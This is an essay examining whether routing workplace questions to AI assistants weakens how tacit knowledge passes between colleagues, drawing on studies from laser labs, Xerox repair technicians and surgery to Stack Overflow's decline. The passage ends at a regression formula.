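# Do AI assistants weaken the networks through which tacit knowledge spreads at work?

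## What tacit knowledge networks are and how they could erode

People learn much of the skill they use at work from their colleagues. They ask questions, watch others do the job, take correction, and learn over months who knows what. Since the end of 2022, many have also been able to ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, a system built on a large language model that answers questions in ordinary language. Its answers are quick and often good. But colleagues who answer a question often pass on more than the answer. It is not yet clear whether the rest will be lost or spread in another way, or whether assistants will spread expertise further than colleagues ever did.

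A new engineer might try to put a change to her company's software live and find that the deployment fails. She asks the senior colleague at the next desk why. He reads the log and tells her that one setting has the wrong value. Without being asked, he also tells her never to deploy on the last evening of the month, because the billing run uses the same database, and to go to Marta, who wrote the deployment script, next time. The exchange takes ten minutes. An assistant with access to the log could have found the wrong setting in seconds, but the engineer would not have asked it about billing or Marta, because she didn't know there was anything to ask.

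*More Than an Answer*, a study of how people get information from one another at work, sorts what they receive into five kinds: solutions (both facts and know-how), referrals to other people or to databases, help in reformulating the problem, validation, and legitimation. Learning which setting was wrong was a solution, and being pointed to Marta was a referral. The person asking would get validation if her colleague agreed that her fix looked right, and legitimation if she could tell a manager that he had agreed. The source's expertise, the asker's expertise, and the relationship between the two people all predicted what people received.

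### What people know and cannot say

The warning about billing is easy to put into words, but nobody had got round to writing it down. Other things the senior colleague knows are harder to pass on. He skimmed a long log and stopped at the right line, and if she had asked him how, he might have said only that it looked off.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this sort of knowledge its name. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses cycling as an example. A rider keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may do so even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule for balancing, though nobody learns to ride from it: to correct a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle.

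Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words and that others learn mainly by working alongside them. Codified knowledge is written down so that others can use it without its author, as in a manual or a page on the company wiki. Polanyi saw the two as complementary, because a text becomes useful only as its reader absorbs it into a skill. Someone who has memorised a driving manual but never seen a car still has to practise driving, and a medical student cannot use a textbook's list of symptoms until she has learned to apply it at the bedside. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, makes the same distinction with the example of an investment bank, where filling in a financial model is standard procedure, but choosing the right model and spotting the anomaly that the procedure misses take judgement.

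For AI, it matters a good deal whether knowledge can't be put into words or just hasn't been. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for a system through which colleagues' AI agents would share what their users know, borrows three categories from the sociologist Harry Collins. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group as a whole, and relational tacit knowledge sits in individual practice and in exchanges between people. According to the proposal, records of people's work with an AI can begin to approximate only the relational kind. The billing warning is an example of that kind. If the senior colleague had once typed it to an assistant that kept notes, the next newcomer could have got it from the notes. His skill at reading logs is different. An assistant may well read logs better than he does, but that doesn't improve the new engineer's own ability to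 read them.

### The people around a beginner

In a passage that Ide quotes, Polanyi explained that people acquire such an eye by example. The apprentice watches and copies the master, unconsciously picking up rules that the master himself could not state. The anthropologist Jean Lave and her co-author Etienne Wenger extended this from a pair to a group in their 1991 book, *Situated Learning*. In the extracts that New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* reprints, newcomers start at the edge of a community and move towards full participation, learning the skill as part of becoming a member. The groups in the book include midwives, tailors and meat cutters. A community of practice, in this sense, is a set of people who do the same kind of work, whether or not they share an employer, and learn it from one another by taking part.

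Apprenticeship is learning a trade by doing useful work under someone more skilled, whether or not there is a formal contract. The new engineer is an apprentice by this definition, and so is a junior lawyer. Lave and Wenger did not treat traditional apprenticeship as the whole of learning at work, as the podcast Talking About Organizations points out; they saw it as one form among many, and others involve no formal arrangement between a master and a pupil. Mentorship is a continuing relationship in which an experienced person guides a particular beginner, and the two may never work on the same thing. (Ide uses "mentor" for the expert whom a beginner works under, which merges the two ideas.)

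Marta's name is part of another kind of knowledge called transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compared it to a set of separate computers, each keeping a short directory of what the others store. People begin with stereotypes about who is likely to know what, then correct the directory through contact. They notice who agreed to handle a subject, who seems to know more about it, and who heard the latest news. Wegner and colleagues called this "directory updating". The entries would probably become outdated if the members stopped talking.

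Wegner and colleagues also tested whether such arrangements exist. They asked 59 dating couples to memorise items from seven subjects, some working with their own partner and some with a stranger. When nobody was assigned subjects, real couples recalled 31.4 items between them and pairs of strangers recalled 27.6. When the experimenters told each person which subjects to cover, strangers recalled 30.1 and real couples only 23.8, because the imposed scheme interfered with the one they already had. Students memorising trivia are very different from an engineering department, but the result gives some reason to think that a tacit division of memory is real and that a sensible-looking reorganisation can damage it.

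All of this together makes up a knowledge network: the pattern of who asks, advises, observes and corrects whom in a workplace or profession.

### Putting an assistant first in line

Routing means that an institution makes an assistant the first place people take their questions. It can do this by rule, by the design of its tools, or by letting a habit form.

Software companies have described the design route in some detail. Zhu, Fu and Li (2024), in *Genie*, report that staff at Uber were posting around 45,000 questions a month in internal support channels and then waiting for the engineer on call. The company added a bot that searches the internal wiki and earlier questions, replies first, and offers a button for reaching a human. Slack's *Empowering Engineers with AI* describes a bot that first sorts each post, separating how-to questions from requests for a person to do something or review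 code.

The closest match to the failed deployment is in Wix's *When AI Becomes Your On-Call Teammate*. When a data pipeline fails, a bot reads the logs, works out the cause and sometimes drafts the repair. In one example, a pipeline stalled because a table it depended on was late. The bot looked up which team owned the table and alerted that team, "bypassing the downstream engineer entirely". The engineer avoided a tedious search but also missed a chance to learn who owned the table.

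These are all grounded assistants, meaning they draw on the institution's own documents and records. The three companies judge them mainly by hours saved and users' ratings, and none reports what newcomers learned. Employees can also get into the habit of asking AI first without any company policy or system designed to make them do so. HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes employees who turn to AI for advice on their work before they try a manager or a colleague.

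### The erosion claim

The worry that routing weakens the network rests on a chain of five links:

1. Questions that would have gone to a colleague go to the assistant.
2. Exchanges between people fall.
3. Whatever came along with a colleague's answer disappears.
4. Beginners gain less skill.
5. In time, the supply of experts shrinks.

Every link is a factual claim that could turn out false even if all the earlier ones are true.

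A question has moved to the assistant only if it would otherwise have gone to a person. Usage figures alone cannot establish this, because people ask assistants many things that they would have looked up or would never have asked a colleague. They may also try the assistant, find it unreliable and go back to asking people. The evidence here comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where programmers had been asking strangers for help since 2008, from tests of the quality of assistants' technical advice, and from surveys of where employees take their questions.

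Asking a bot instead of a colleague doesn't necessarily reduce how much colleagues talk, either. The bot can't answer every question. Zhu and colleagues put the helpfulness rate of Uber's bot at 48.9% in 2024, which left many questions for the engineers on call. People who no longer have to ask colleagues about small things may also feel freer to ask about large ones. Studies of help-seeking, which means asking another person for help with a work problem, are the most relevant evidence here.

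Even if exchanges do fall, the new engineer might still get the warning and the referral over lunch or in a code review. A grounded assistant could also supply some of this, for example by looking up which team owns a table. Legitimation looks much harder to replace, since a manager may give little weight to a chatbot's approval. Researchers were studying what colleagues pass on besides answers well before chatbots, and some institutions have since made deliberate efforts to keep it being passed on.

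Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of use, so the term does not fit beginners who have yet to form the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* therefore separates deskilling from "never-skilling", where AI replaces the mental work that would have formed a skill, and from "mis-skilling", where people learn the AI's errors. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" for much the same thing as never-skilling. Trainees who keep getting solutions from an AI may miss the practice that builds diagnostic skill and confidence in their own judgement. The erosion claim is mostly about skill that never forms. Its weak point is that an assistant can also teach at any hour, so a beginner might learn more from it than from a busy colleague. Experiments that compare people who learn with and without an assistant address this link.

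A decline in the supply of experts would take the longest to appear, because experts take years to form. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) raises this concern about software, where AI increasingly does the routine work through which juniors once built their expertise. Ide adds an economic reason: beginners get access to experts largely in exchange for their labour, which is worth less when a machine can do the same work. The supply could therefore shrink because firms hire fewer beginners, even if those they hire learn as well as before. It could hold up if employers start to teach deliberately what people used to pick up by accident, and a decline would do less harm in a trade that came to need fewer human experts. The main evidence comes from hiring data and formal economic models.

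### The rival chain

In the optimistic account, assistants also take the routine questions, but experts spend some of the time they get back on harder problems and on the beginners who bring them. Meanwhile, the assistant spreads the best workers' methods to everyone else. Wix makes the argument about time and estimates that 675 engineering hours are saved per month. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) supports the argument about methods by citing a rollout among more than 5,000 customer-support workers, in which an assistant trained on successful workers' conversations passed their tacit ways of handling a customer to the rest. If that is typical, assistants themselves spread tacit knowledge. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* argues that the specifications developers write for AI agents may also teach the next developer.

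This chain also has weak links. Freed time goes to beginners only if someone decides that it should, and Wix hopes its engineers will spend theirs designing architecture. The assistant also has to get its methods from workers, and *Expertise capture in workplace AI* notes that workers begin to withhold what they know when they expect an employer to reuse it against them. An assistant trained on last year's best workers will still need good workers to learn from next year. Field experiments inside firms are the best test of the rival chain, though an experiment that lasts some months will provide more evidence about output than about who becomes an expert.

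### Ten questions a week

Both accounts can fit the same usage figures and still imply different effects on learning. Suppose a beginner asks her senior colleague ten questions a week, seven routine and three hard. Her company then brings in an AI assistant, and she takes 80% of the routine questions and 20% of the hard ones to it instead. That is 5.6 routine questions and 0.6 hard ones, or 6.2 in all. Her exchanges with the colleague fall by 62%, but the hard ones fall by only 20%, from 3 a week to 2.4.

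How much learning she loses depends on how much she learned from the routine questions. Let a hard exchange be worth one unit of tacit learning and a routine exchange *r* units. She used to gain 7*r* + 3 units a week and now forgoes 5.6*r* + 0.6 of them, so the share lost is (5.6*r* + 0.6) / (7*r* + 3). If each exchange takes ten minutes, her colleague also saves 62 minutes a week, and he could spend some of that time talking with her more about hard problems.

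| Worth of a routine exchange, relative to a hard one | Share of learning lost | Extra minutes on hard problems that would make it good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 6 |
| A quarter | 42% | 20 |
| Half | 52% | 34 |
| The same | 62% | 62 |

If routine questions teach nothing, the rival chain easily outweighs the loss, because repairing it takes only six minutes of the hour the colleague saves. If they teach as much as hard ones, repairing the loss takes the whole hour, and the company has saved none of his time. The loss also rises fastest when routine questions teach little, so it doubles even if they teach only a quarter as much as hard ones.

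In the main version of Ide's model, every routine task gives a beginner the same access to the expert's know-how. In an extension, some tasks give none, so a firm can automate those tasks without harming learning.

The example leaves out anything the assistant itself teaches, which would reduce the loss. It also assumes that only a fifth of hard questions move to the assistant, a guess that looks less plausible each year as AI agents take on broader professional tasks. If the assistant took 80% of the hard questions too, the loss would be 80% regardless of how much the routine ones were worth.

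But while hard questions still go mostly to people, the effect depends almost entirely on *r*, which we can't measure by counting questions. A log would have listed the failed deployment as routine, since it took ten minutes and the answer was one wrong setting, yet the billing warning came up in the same conversation. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to watch people at work, as they were doing decades before AI assistants existed.

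## How skill was found to pass between people before chatbots, 1958 to 2022

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued largely from reflection and from examples that any reader could check. Other researchers later studied how people picked up skill in particular workplaces: laser laboratories, photocopier repair rounds, consulting teams, a sales centre, a software company and operating theatres. None of them set out to measure *r*, the worth of a routine exchange compared with a hard one, but their work gives a much better idea of it than a count of questions could.

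### A laser that nobody could build from the page

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, after two years of military secrecy. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure") was not large, and its equipment was inexpensive, at £500 to £2,000. Someone who had built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building the laser spread from North America to seven British laboratories, and interviewed people in both places. The skill was convenient to study because a working laser showed that a laboratory had learned it.

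Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged people with one. In four of the 12 transfers he mapped, someone moved for a long stay. Attempts that followed a visit often failed, which led to more visits and calls.

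One detail missing from the written sources was where to put a heavy capacitor. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), an interview given half a century later, Collins explains that the circuit diagram showed the capacitor joined to the laser's top electrode. People working from the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long and its inductance (its opposition to a changing current) too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen done there.

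This is a good example of what a visit can teach, but a weaker one of knowledge that nobody can put into words, because "keep the lead short" is enough once someone understands the problem. Collins made a stronger claim in 1974, that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state even in principle. His laser builders do not fully establish this, because scientists left some of the missing information out of their articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always proved its authors had done the work but never enabled anyone else to do it. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The one American laboratory he knew to be following it still telephoned the authors first, and changed its electrode material as a result.

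Collins's later case is harder to explain by secrecy or poor writing. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates. Western laboratories tried for years to repeat the measurements and succeeded only in 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western laboratories.

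Experts also pass on mistakes. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British laboratory found the machining impossible, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well, so consulting a second expert would have helped the first British laboratory more than finding a better one.

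Two smaller findings bear more directly on assistants. First, people twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the details were not enough. Second, laboratories that saw each other as competitors let visitors in because turning them away would have looked bad. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One scientist described this as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The tactic worked because visitors, like the engineer with the failed deployment, didn't know what they needed to ask.

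### Stories about photocopiers

In the 1980s, Julian Orr, an anthropologist employed by Xerox, studied the technicians who repaired its office copiers. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) reports the company's official position that technicians needed only to be able to read and use hand tools, because the service manual would supply the other knowledge needed. The manual consisted largely of decision trees, in which the technician ran a test and, depending on the result, ran another or replaced a part.

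Orr took the technicians' training course and then went on calls with them. According to Brand's retelling in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, the technicians mostly worked alone but ate together whenever they could, and talked about machines over those meals. Their favourite kind of story was the "war story", a very short account of a baffling fault and how someone had found its cause.

In one story Orr recorded, a copier's new circuit board no longer burned out when a part called a dicorotron short-circuited, but the fault had become harder to diagnose. The copier now shut down and displayed an error code, E053, that could have many causes. The manual listed components to replace for E053, but dicorotrons were not among them. If the technician kept running the machine until it failed again, a second code would occasionally appear, and the manual's entry for that code led directly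 to the faulty part. The teller and a colleague had spent four hours working this out, and everyone who heard the story could now find the fault in minutes.

The fact would also have helped if it had been in a manual, but telling it as a story had some advantages. Orr and Crowfoot point out that a story included the circumstances along with the facts, so a listener could judge whether her own machine was in the same situation. She also knew the person telling it and how good he was. In a passage quoted in Cox's *Reproducing Knowledge* (2007), Orr wrote that this made the story more credible than the information from the machine, which was often unreliable. If she looked confused, the teller could also fill in the detail.

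Some of the technicians' skill had little to do with copiers. They taught customers how to describe a fault, and they looked through the wastepaper for bad copies before believing the customer's description. Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, drew on Orr's work to argue more generally that the way people work usually differs fundamentally from the way manuals, training programmes and job descriptions present it. An institution that loads only its manuals into an assistant will therefore give it a partly inaccurate account of the job.

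Many Xerox managers read Orr's findings as evidence of how much time the technicians wasted. Cox reports that one early reaction was to put up posters telling people not to spend time on war stories. A manager in Denver took the opposite view. He had noticed that the man repairing his furnace talked to his colleagues by radio all day, and the district gave five groups of technicians portable radios so they could do the same. After six months, the technicians said that the radios helped with diagnosis, morale and the training of newcomers. Head office wanted savings in dollars and, as Brand tells it, concluded that more efficient technicians meant it could employ fewer of them. The people who planned the trial had worried from the start that the company would respond to any gain by increasing the workload. Employers could respond in the same way to the time an AI assistant saves.

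### Why Eureka worked

Xerox had also tried artificial intelligence. In 1991, after several years' work, researchers at PARC, its research centre in California, showed some technicians an expert system for diagnosing faults. The technicians thought it ingenious but not much use, because it covered only common faults, which they all already knew how to fix. The researchers then gave up trying to replace the experts' talk and built Eureka, a database in which technicians could write down what they had learned for others to find.

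Each entry, or tip, stated a problem, its cause and a solution. Brand reproduces one about coated paper that jams in a particular tray. Its author wrote that the paper should go in with the curl facing down, contrary to what technicians had learned in training. The tip ends with his name, his employee number and an invitation to get in touch. In the terms of *More Than an Answer*, a reader got both a solution and a referral. The technicians were used to combining the two. According to KMWorld's *Revisting the Knowledge Company of the Year*, the notes they kept for themselves often held only a name and a telephone number.

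Xerox France tried an early version of Eureka on 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar colleagues who didn't have it. After two months, the technicians with Eureka spent about 10% less on parts and about 10% less time on the average job. The company then gave it to all 1,300 of its French technicians, who consulted it more than twice a week on average. Within a year they were adding about one approved tip a day, and a fifth of them had contributed. Canada followed in 1997 and saved 5 to 8% on maintenance.

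Many companies were building knowledge-management systems in the 1990s, but few had results like Eureka's. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Knowledge Sharing Deliver on Its Promises*, the management researcher Martine Haas said that firms were spending large sums to capture what their people knew, and that a significant number weren't getting full value for the money. No controlled study compares Eureka with the systems that disappointed, but its history offers several likely reasons for the difference.

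Technicians wrote tips only when the existing advice hadn't solved a problem, so the tips covered faults that they actually got stuck on. A local expert worked on each tip with its author, and then other technicians and engineers checked it, so people could trust the tips. Contributors also got credit. Xerox France had offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design the system declined because they feared that payment would bring in more tips of lower quality. They asked for their names on the tips instead. At a meeting in Canada, colleagues gave one contributor a standing ovation.

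How Xerox introduced the system also mattered. In France and Canada, respected technicians showed it to their colleagues. In the United States, the company posted CD-ROMs to managers and asked them to pass them on, and use spread slowly until enthusiasts began persuading their workmates. Eventually all 25,000 of Xerox's technicians had it. The database was much the same in each country, so the contrast is a fairly good sign that a store of written knowledge depends on the network around it.

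The main accounts of Eureka's success call for some caution because they come from people at Xerox, which was selling it as a product. Cox, who worked only from published accounts, also found that a public relations firm had advised the company to improve its image by publicising research at PARC. He accepts that Eureka saved money but objects that turning stories into tips lost information. The database had no room for a machine's particular history or for how to handle its owner, and readers couldn't interrupt the author to ask what a tip meant.

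That loss might have done real damage if Eureka had replaced the lunches and the radio conversations, but as far as the published accounts show, it didn't. Technicians named the radios and Eureka as the two best things Xerox had ever given them. One man said that attending to how others had found their workarounds helped him develop his own skills. This favours the rival chain, because it suggests that someone who reads a good solution may learn from it as well as use it.

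### Documents saved time, advisers improved the work

Eureka's users could learn from both the database and each other, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Haas and Hansen (2007), in *Different Knowledge, Different Benefits*, came closer to separating the two in a study of a large American consulting firm. They examined 182 teams that were preparing bids for new contracts, using documents from the firm's databases and advice from colleagues outside the team. Senior people at the firm expected that if consultants shared enough documents, they would need less advice, which was more expensive.

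The researchers surveyed each team's leader about four inputs: the quality of the documents, how much reworking they needed, how much relevant experience the advisers had, and how much effort the advisers put in. They also asked about three results: whether the team had saved time by using the firm's existing knowledge, whether the proposal was among the best the leader had seen at the firm, and whether the team had conveyed the firm's particular strengths to the client. Nearly all the answers were on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated change in each result for a one-point rise in each input, after allowing for factors such as contract size and the leader's experience. A dash means the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.

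| One point more of | Time saved | Quality of the proposal | Competence conveyed to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document quality | +0.36 | – | – |
| Document reworking | −0.40 | – | – |
| Advisers' experience | – | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Advisers' lack of effort | – | −0.17 | – |

Good documents saved time, while experienced advisers made for better proposals and more convincing teams, so the two were not substitutes. The last column is close to legitimation, as discussed in the first section. Consultants often took an expert along to the client or printed the expert's name in the proposal, but clients never saw the database.

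Documents may have improved proposal quality indirectly, by saving time that teams could then spend on the proposal. Each point of document quality went with 0.36 points of time saved, and each point of time saved went with a 0.15-point rise in proposal quality. The indirect effect of a point of document quality would therefore be about 0.05 points, less than a third of the 0.18 from a point of adviser experience. The rival chain relies on this mechanism, which seems to have worked here, but weakly.

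These effects are modest, and the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The estimates for advisers' effort and for reinvested time would both fail the usual test of statistical significance. All the data rest on the judgement of one person per team. Haas and Hansen took care to address this, for instance by checking that leaders who didn't yet know the outcome of their bids answered much like the rest. They could not rule out that better teams attracted better advisers, though the teams were temporary and had no track record. *When using knowledge can hurt performance* (Haas and Hansen, 2005) had earlier found that whether sales teams gained at all from using the firm's knowledge depended on the situation.

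### Putting people together on purpose

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) tested whether contact itself makes people better at their jobs by changing how much of it sales agents had at a company that sold services by telephone. For four weeks, some agents had a structured meeting with a randomly chosen partner. They wrote down what had gone well and badly in their recent calls, then asked each other for advice. Other pairs had no such meeting but could earn a bonus based on their joint sales. A third group had both, and the rest carried on as usual.

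Average sales rose by more than 24% among agents who had the meetings. The bonus alone also raised sales, but that gain faded once the bonus stopped, while the gain from the meetings was still there at least 20 weeks later. The agents had most likely learned something, since gains from extra effort or a friendly atmosphere would probably have worn off. Those with a strong partner gained the most, which also suggests learning.

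The 24% effect is very large for a few conversations, especially since the salespeople worked in the same place and could already have asked each other for advice. Paying them for a partner's results achieved less than giving them a reason to ask, so the main obstacle had been reluctance to seek advice, which later studies of help-seeking examine. A workplace can therefore lose much of the value of its experts even without AI, and an assistant that people felt free to question might recover some of it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 24% came from selling methods that an assistant could have passed on just as well.

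Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied a weaker form of contact, sitting near colleagues. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, a working paper first circulated in 2023, covers software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some teams worked in one building, and others were split between the two. When the offices closed for the pandemic in 2020, the teams that had sat together lost their advantage, while the split teams had much less to lose. Comparing the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between them, such as one having better engineers.

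Before the closure, engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more feedback on their code. The gap largely disappeared afterward. The feedback was written online, in a system that worked equally well from either building, yet colleagues who saw each other in person wrote to each other more. A single teammate in the other building reduced feedback even among those who still sat together, perhaps because the team moved its discussions online to include everyone.

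Engineers who sat together wrote less code, and the loss was greatest for senior engineers, who gave much of the feedback. Engineers who sat near their teammates also got smaller raises at first but larger ones later. By seating teams together, the company gave up some of its senior engineers' output in exchange for juniors who would be worth more in a few years, provided they stayed.

### When the expert no longer needs a second pair of hands

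The beginners described so far learned from people who chose to help them. In a traditional apprenticeship, the expert also needs the beginner. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane spent two years observing surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon cannot do everything alone, so a trainee has to hold back tissue, manage bleeding and stitch. She works within reach of someone who can correct her, and takes over more of the operation as she improves. She learns by taking part, much as Lave and Wenger described.

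With a surgical robot, one surgeon at a console could control all the instruments and no longer needed a trainee's help. A trainee who took over would be slower and make more mistakes. Many trainees therefore spent most of a robotic operation watching. Hospitals still used the approved method of teaching, in which trainees learn by gradually doing more, but trainees now had little to do. Most of them qualified without becoming competent with the robot.

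A minority of trainees did learn robotic surgery. They had specialised in it early, at the expense of their general training. They practised on simulators and watched recordings of operations for hours. They also looked for chances to operate with less supervision than the rules required, so they could struggle with a problem before anybody stepped in. Beane calls this shadow learning because it was hidden and bent the profession's norms. It produced a few good robotic surgeons, but their training was narrow. Because nobody could discuss openly how they had learned, the hospitals learned little that would help the next group.

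The trainees in this study learned less because the machine had changed who did the work, not because they had stopped asking questions or the surgeons had become less willing to teach. If an AI system drafts the contract or writes the code, the senior lawyer or engineer may have as little reason to involve a junior as the surgeon at the console did. The erosion claim starts from questions, so it might not account for this loss at all. A hospital that looked only at its few successful young robotic surgeons would also have wrongly concluded that training was going well.

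Beane's evidence is ethnographic, so it is much better at showing how trainees lost their part in the work than how many did across the profession. Surgery is also unusual in that a trainee cannot try again on the same patient, whereas a junior programmer can take a finished program apart at home.

### What asking costs the people who know

Defenders of AI assistants can fairly object that this research makes asking a colleague sound better than it is. The same studies provide evidence that asking takes time from the people whose time is most valuable, that only a few of them bear this burden, and that not everyone gets to ask.

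Colleagues outside the consulting team spent an average of about 133 hours helping with each bid, more than three working weeks, and this estimate leaves out anyone who helped for an hour or less. Once Haas and Hansen accounted for the advisers' experience and effort, the amount of advice had no reliable effect on quality. Some of that help could presumably have come from a good document or a good assistant.

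Overload was clearest among the laser builders. One British government laboratory was well ahead of the others and willing to talk, so nearly everyone went there. The enquiries became a burden, and over time the laboratory became harder to reach. In Canada, one of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and his own development programme stood still for that year. Neither problem would have arisen if the others could have got the basics elsewhere.

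Access to help was also uneven. Almost every laboratory told Collins that it preferred to help those who had something to offer in return. One North American link existed because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the laboratory he needed. A beginner with no such connections and nothing to trade would have done badly. An AI assistant requires neither. At the software company, sitting near colleagues had stronger effects on women. They received more mentoring but also gave more, so they lost more output.

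These costs are a strong reason to send people to a machine with questions that teach little. But some of these exchanges may maintain the relationships through which people later share skills. Six of the 12 transfers of laser-building skill followed earlier exchanges about other things, such as electronics or different lasers. When a laboratory needed something difficult and valuable, it went to people it had already traded smaller favours with. The worked example in the first section counted only what a beginner learns from each question. A routine question could teach her nothing, making *r* zero, and still be the reason a senior colleague takes her call when she has a hard one.

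Helpers also benefit from being asked. Orr observed that technicians worked alone, so they could become known for skill only by telling others what they had done. If colleagues stop asking an expert for help, he saves time but has fewer chances to show what he can do. The directory of who knows what that Wegner and colleagues described may then have outdated information about him, even though he still works there.

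### What to expect of a machine that answers questions

Haas and Hansen expected advisers to improve the quality of work more than documents did, because advisers could fit what they knew to the task and discuss it back and forth. A chatbot can do that too, so it may also improve quality. Someone who knew this research in the autumn of 2022 might have missed this by treating a chatbot as a better kind of document, which would save time but do little for quality. Advisers also affected how competent a team seemed. That effect is more likely to have survived the arrival of chatbots, because a chatbot can't stand beside a consultant in front of a client.

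The cases of the laser builders and the technicians suggest a different worry, that people may not know what to ask. If a diagram omits the length of a lead, a machine that has only the diagram will be misled as easily as a physicist. Studies from the 1970s can't show whether this also holds for an assistant that has read every related paper and can look at a photograph of the bench. But they do suggest checking whether the assistant raises the problem unprompted, and whether it has access to anything that people noticed on the job and didn't publish.

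Beane's study supports the most pessimistic prediction, that where a tool does the beginner's share of the work, most beginners will learn less and a few determined ones will find other ways to learn. The sales experiment supports the opposite prediction for workplaces where people were already too hesitant to ask for help. So even before chatbots, there was no reason to expect the same effect in every workplace.

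None of these researchers could observe a beginner who was able to get a good answer to almost any question without involving another person. The pandemic came closest to cutting people off from their colleagues, but the engineers could still message each other. None of them followed a group long enough to see whether its supply of experts declined.

Eureka's designers never had to consider how a machine that answered technicians' questions would affect their reasons for writing tips. A technician wrote a tip when he had struggled with a new fault, found the answer himself or with a colleague, and wanted to share it under his own name. If a machine had given him the answer, he would have had no discovery to report, and if it had passed on his tip without his name, he would have had less reason to write another. Programmers had meanwhile built a similar system for themselves, open to anyone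 with an internet connection, and at the end of 2022 its users gained another place to ask their questions.

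## Stack Overflow's rise and decline, 2008 to 2026

Before 2008, a programmer who searched the web for an error message often landed on Experts Exchange, a site that showed the question for free but charged about $20 a month to read the answers, which other programmers had written without pay. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former Stack Overflow contributor, describes how this arrangement annoyed the blogger Jeff Atwood. He and Joel Spolsky, who had worked on Excel at Microsoft, built a site where anyone could ask questions and read the answers. Stack Overflow opened to the public in September 2008.

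Older forums listed replies in the order they arrived, so the one that worked might be on page five, below dozens of replies saying "same here". Stack Overflow ranked answers by readers' votes. Votes also earned the author reputation points, which brought privileges. A user needed 15 points to vote a post up, 50 to comment and 125 to vote a post down (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, 2026). The founders wanted each question to resemble an encyclopedia entry, still useful to someone who found it ten years later. That meant keeping one copy of each question, so experienced users closed duplicates and linked them to the earlier thread.

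Like Eureka, the technicians' database at Xerox, Stack Overflow turned private troubleshooting into written advice credited to its author. Eureka tips came from people who had already solved a problem, but Stack Overflow threads started with a question, so the supply of new public answers depended on people getting stuck and having nowhere better to ask.

### Eight years of slow decline

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports question counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the database of Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Users asked more than two million questions a year from 2013 to 2017, and about 207,000 in the busiest month, March 2014. The yearly total fell to 1.76 million in 2019, recovered a little during the pandemic and fell to 1.34 million in 2022. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, users asked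 109,120 questions, a little over half the monthly peak, according to the German site KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

Beginners had good reasons to leave. From 2014 the site cleared out duplicates and weak questions faster. A newcomer could see her question closed within minutes, with a link to an eight-year-old thread that might have little to do with it. An earlier PPC Land article (2026) cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or marked down without explanation. In 2018 Jay Hanlon, a vice-president of the company, admitted in a public post that too many people found the site "hostile or elitist".

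Rivals were also growing. Gergely Orosz (2025) describes in *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* how developers joined programming groups on Discord and Telegram from around 2020 because asking there was more relaxed. A reader of his newsletter blamed the decline on the site's lack of video answers. Questions that moved to Discord still went to people, so part of the early decline was only a change in where developers asked each other for help.

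### Separating ChatGPT from the trend

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) instead compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. The Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault served programmers in countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. Mathematics and MathOverflow covered university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then very bad at.

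Their method was difference-in-differences, as in the study of engineers' seating. They applied it through a regression on weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow, after ChatGPT) + error

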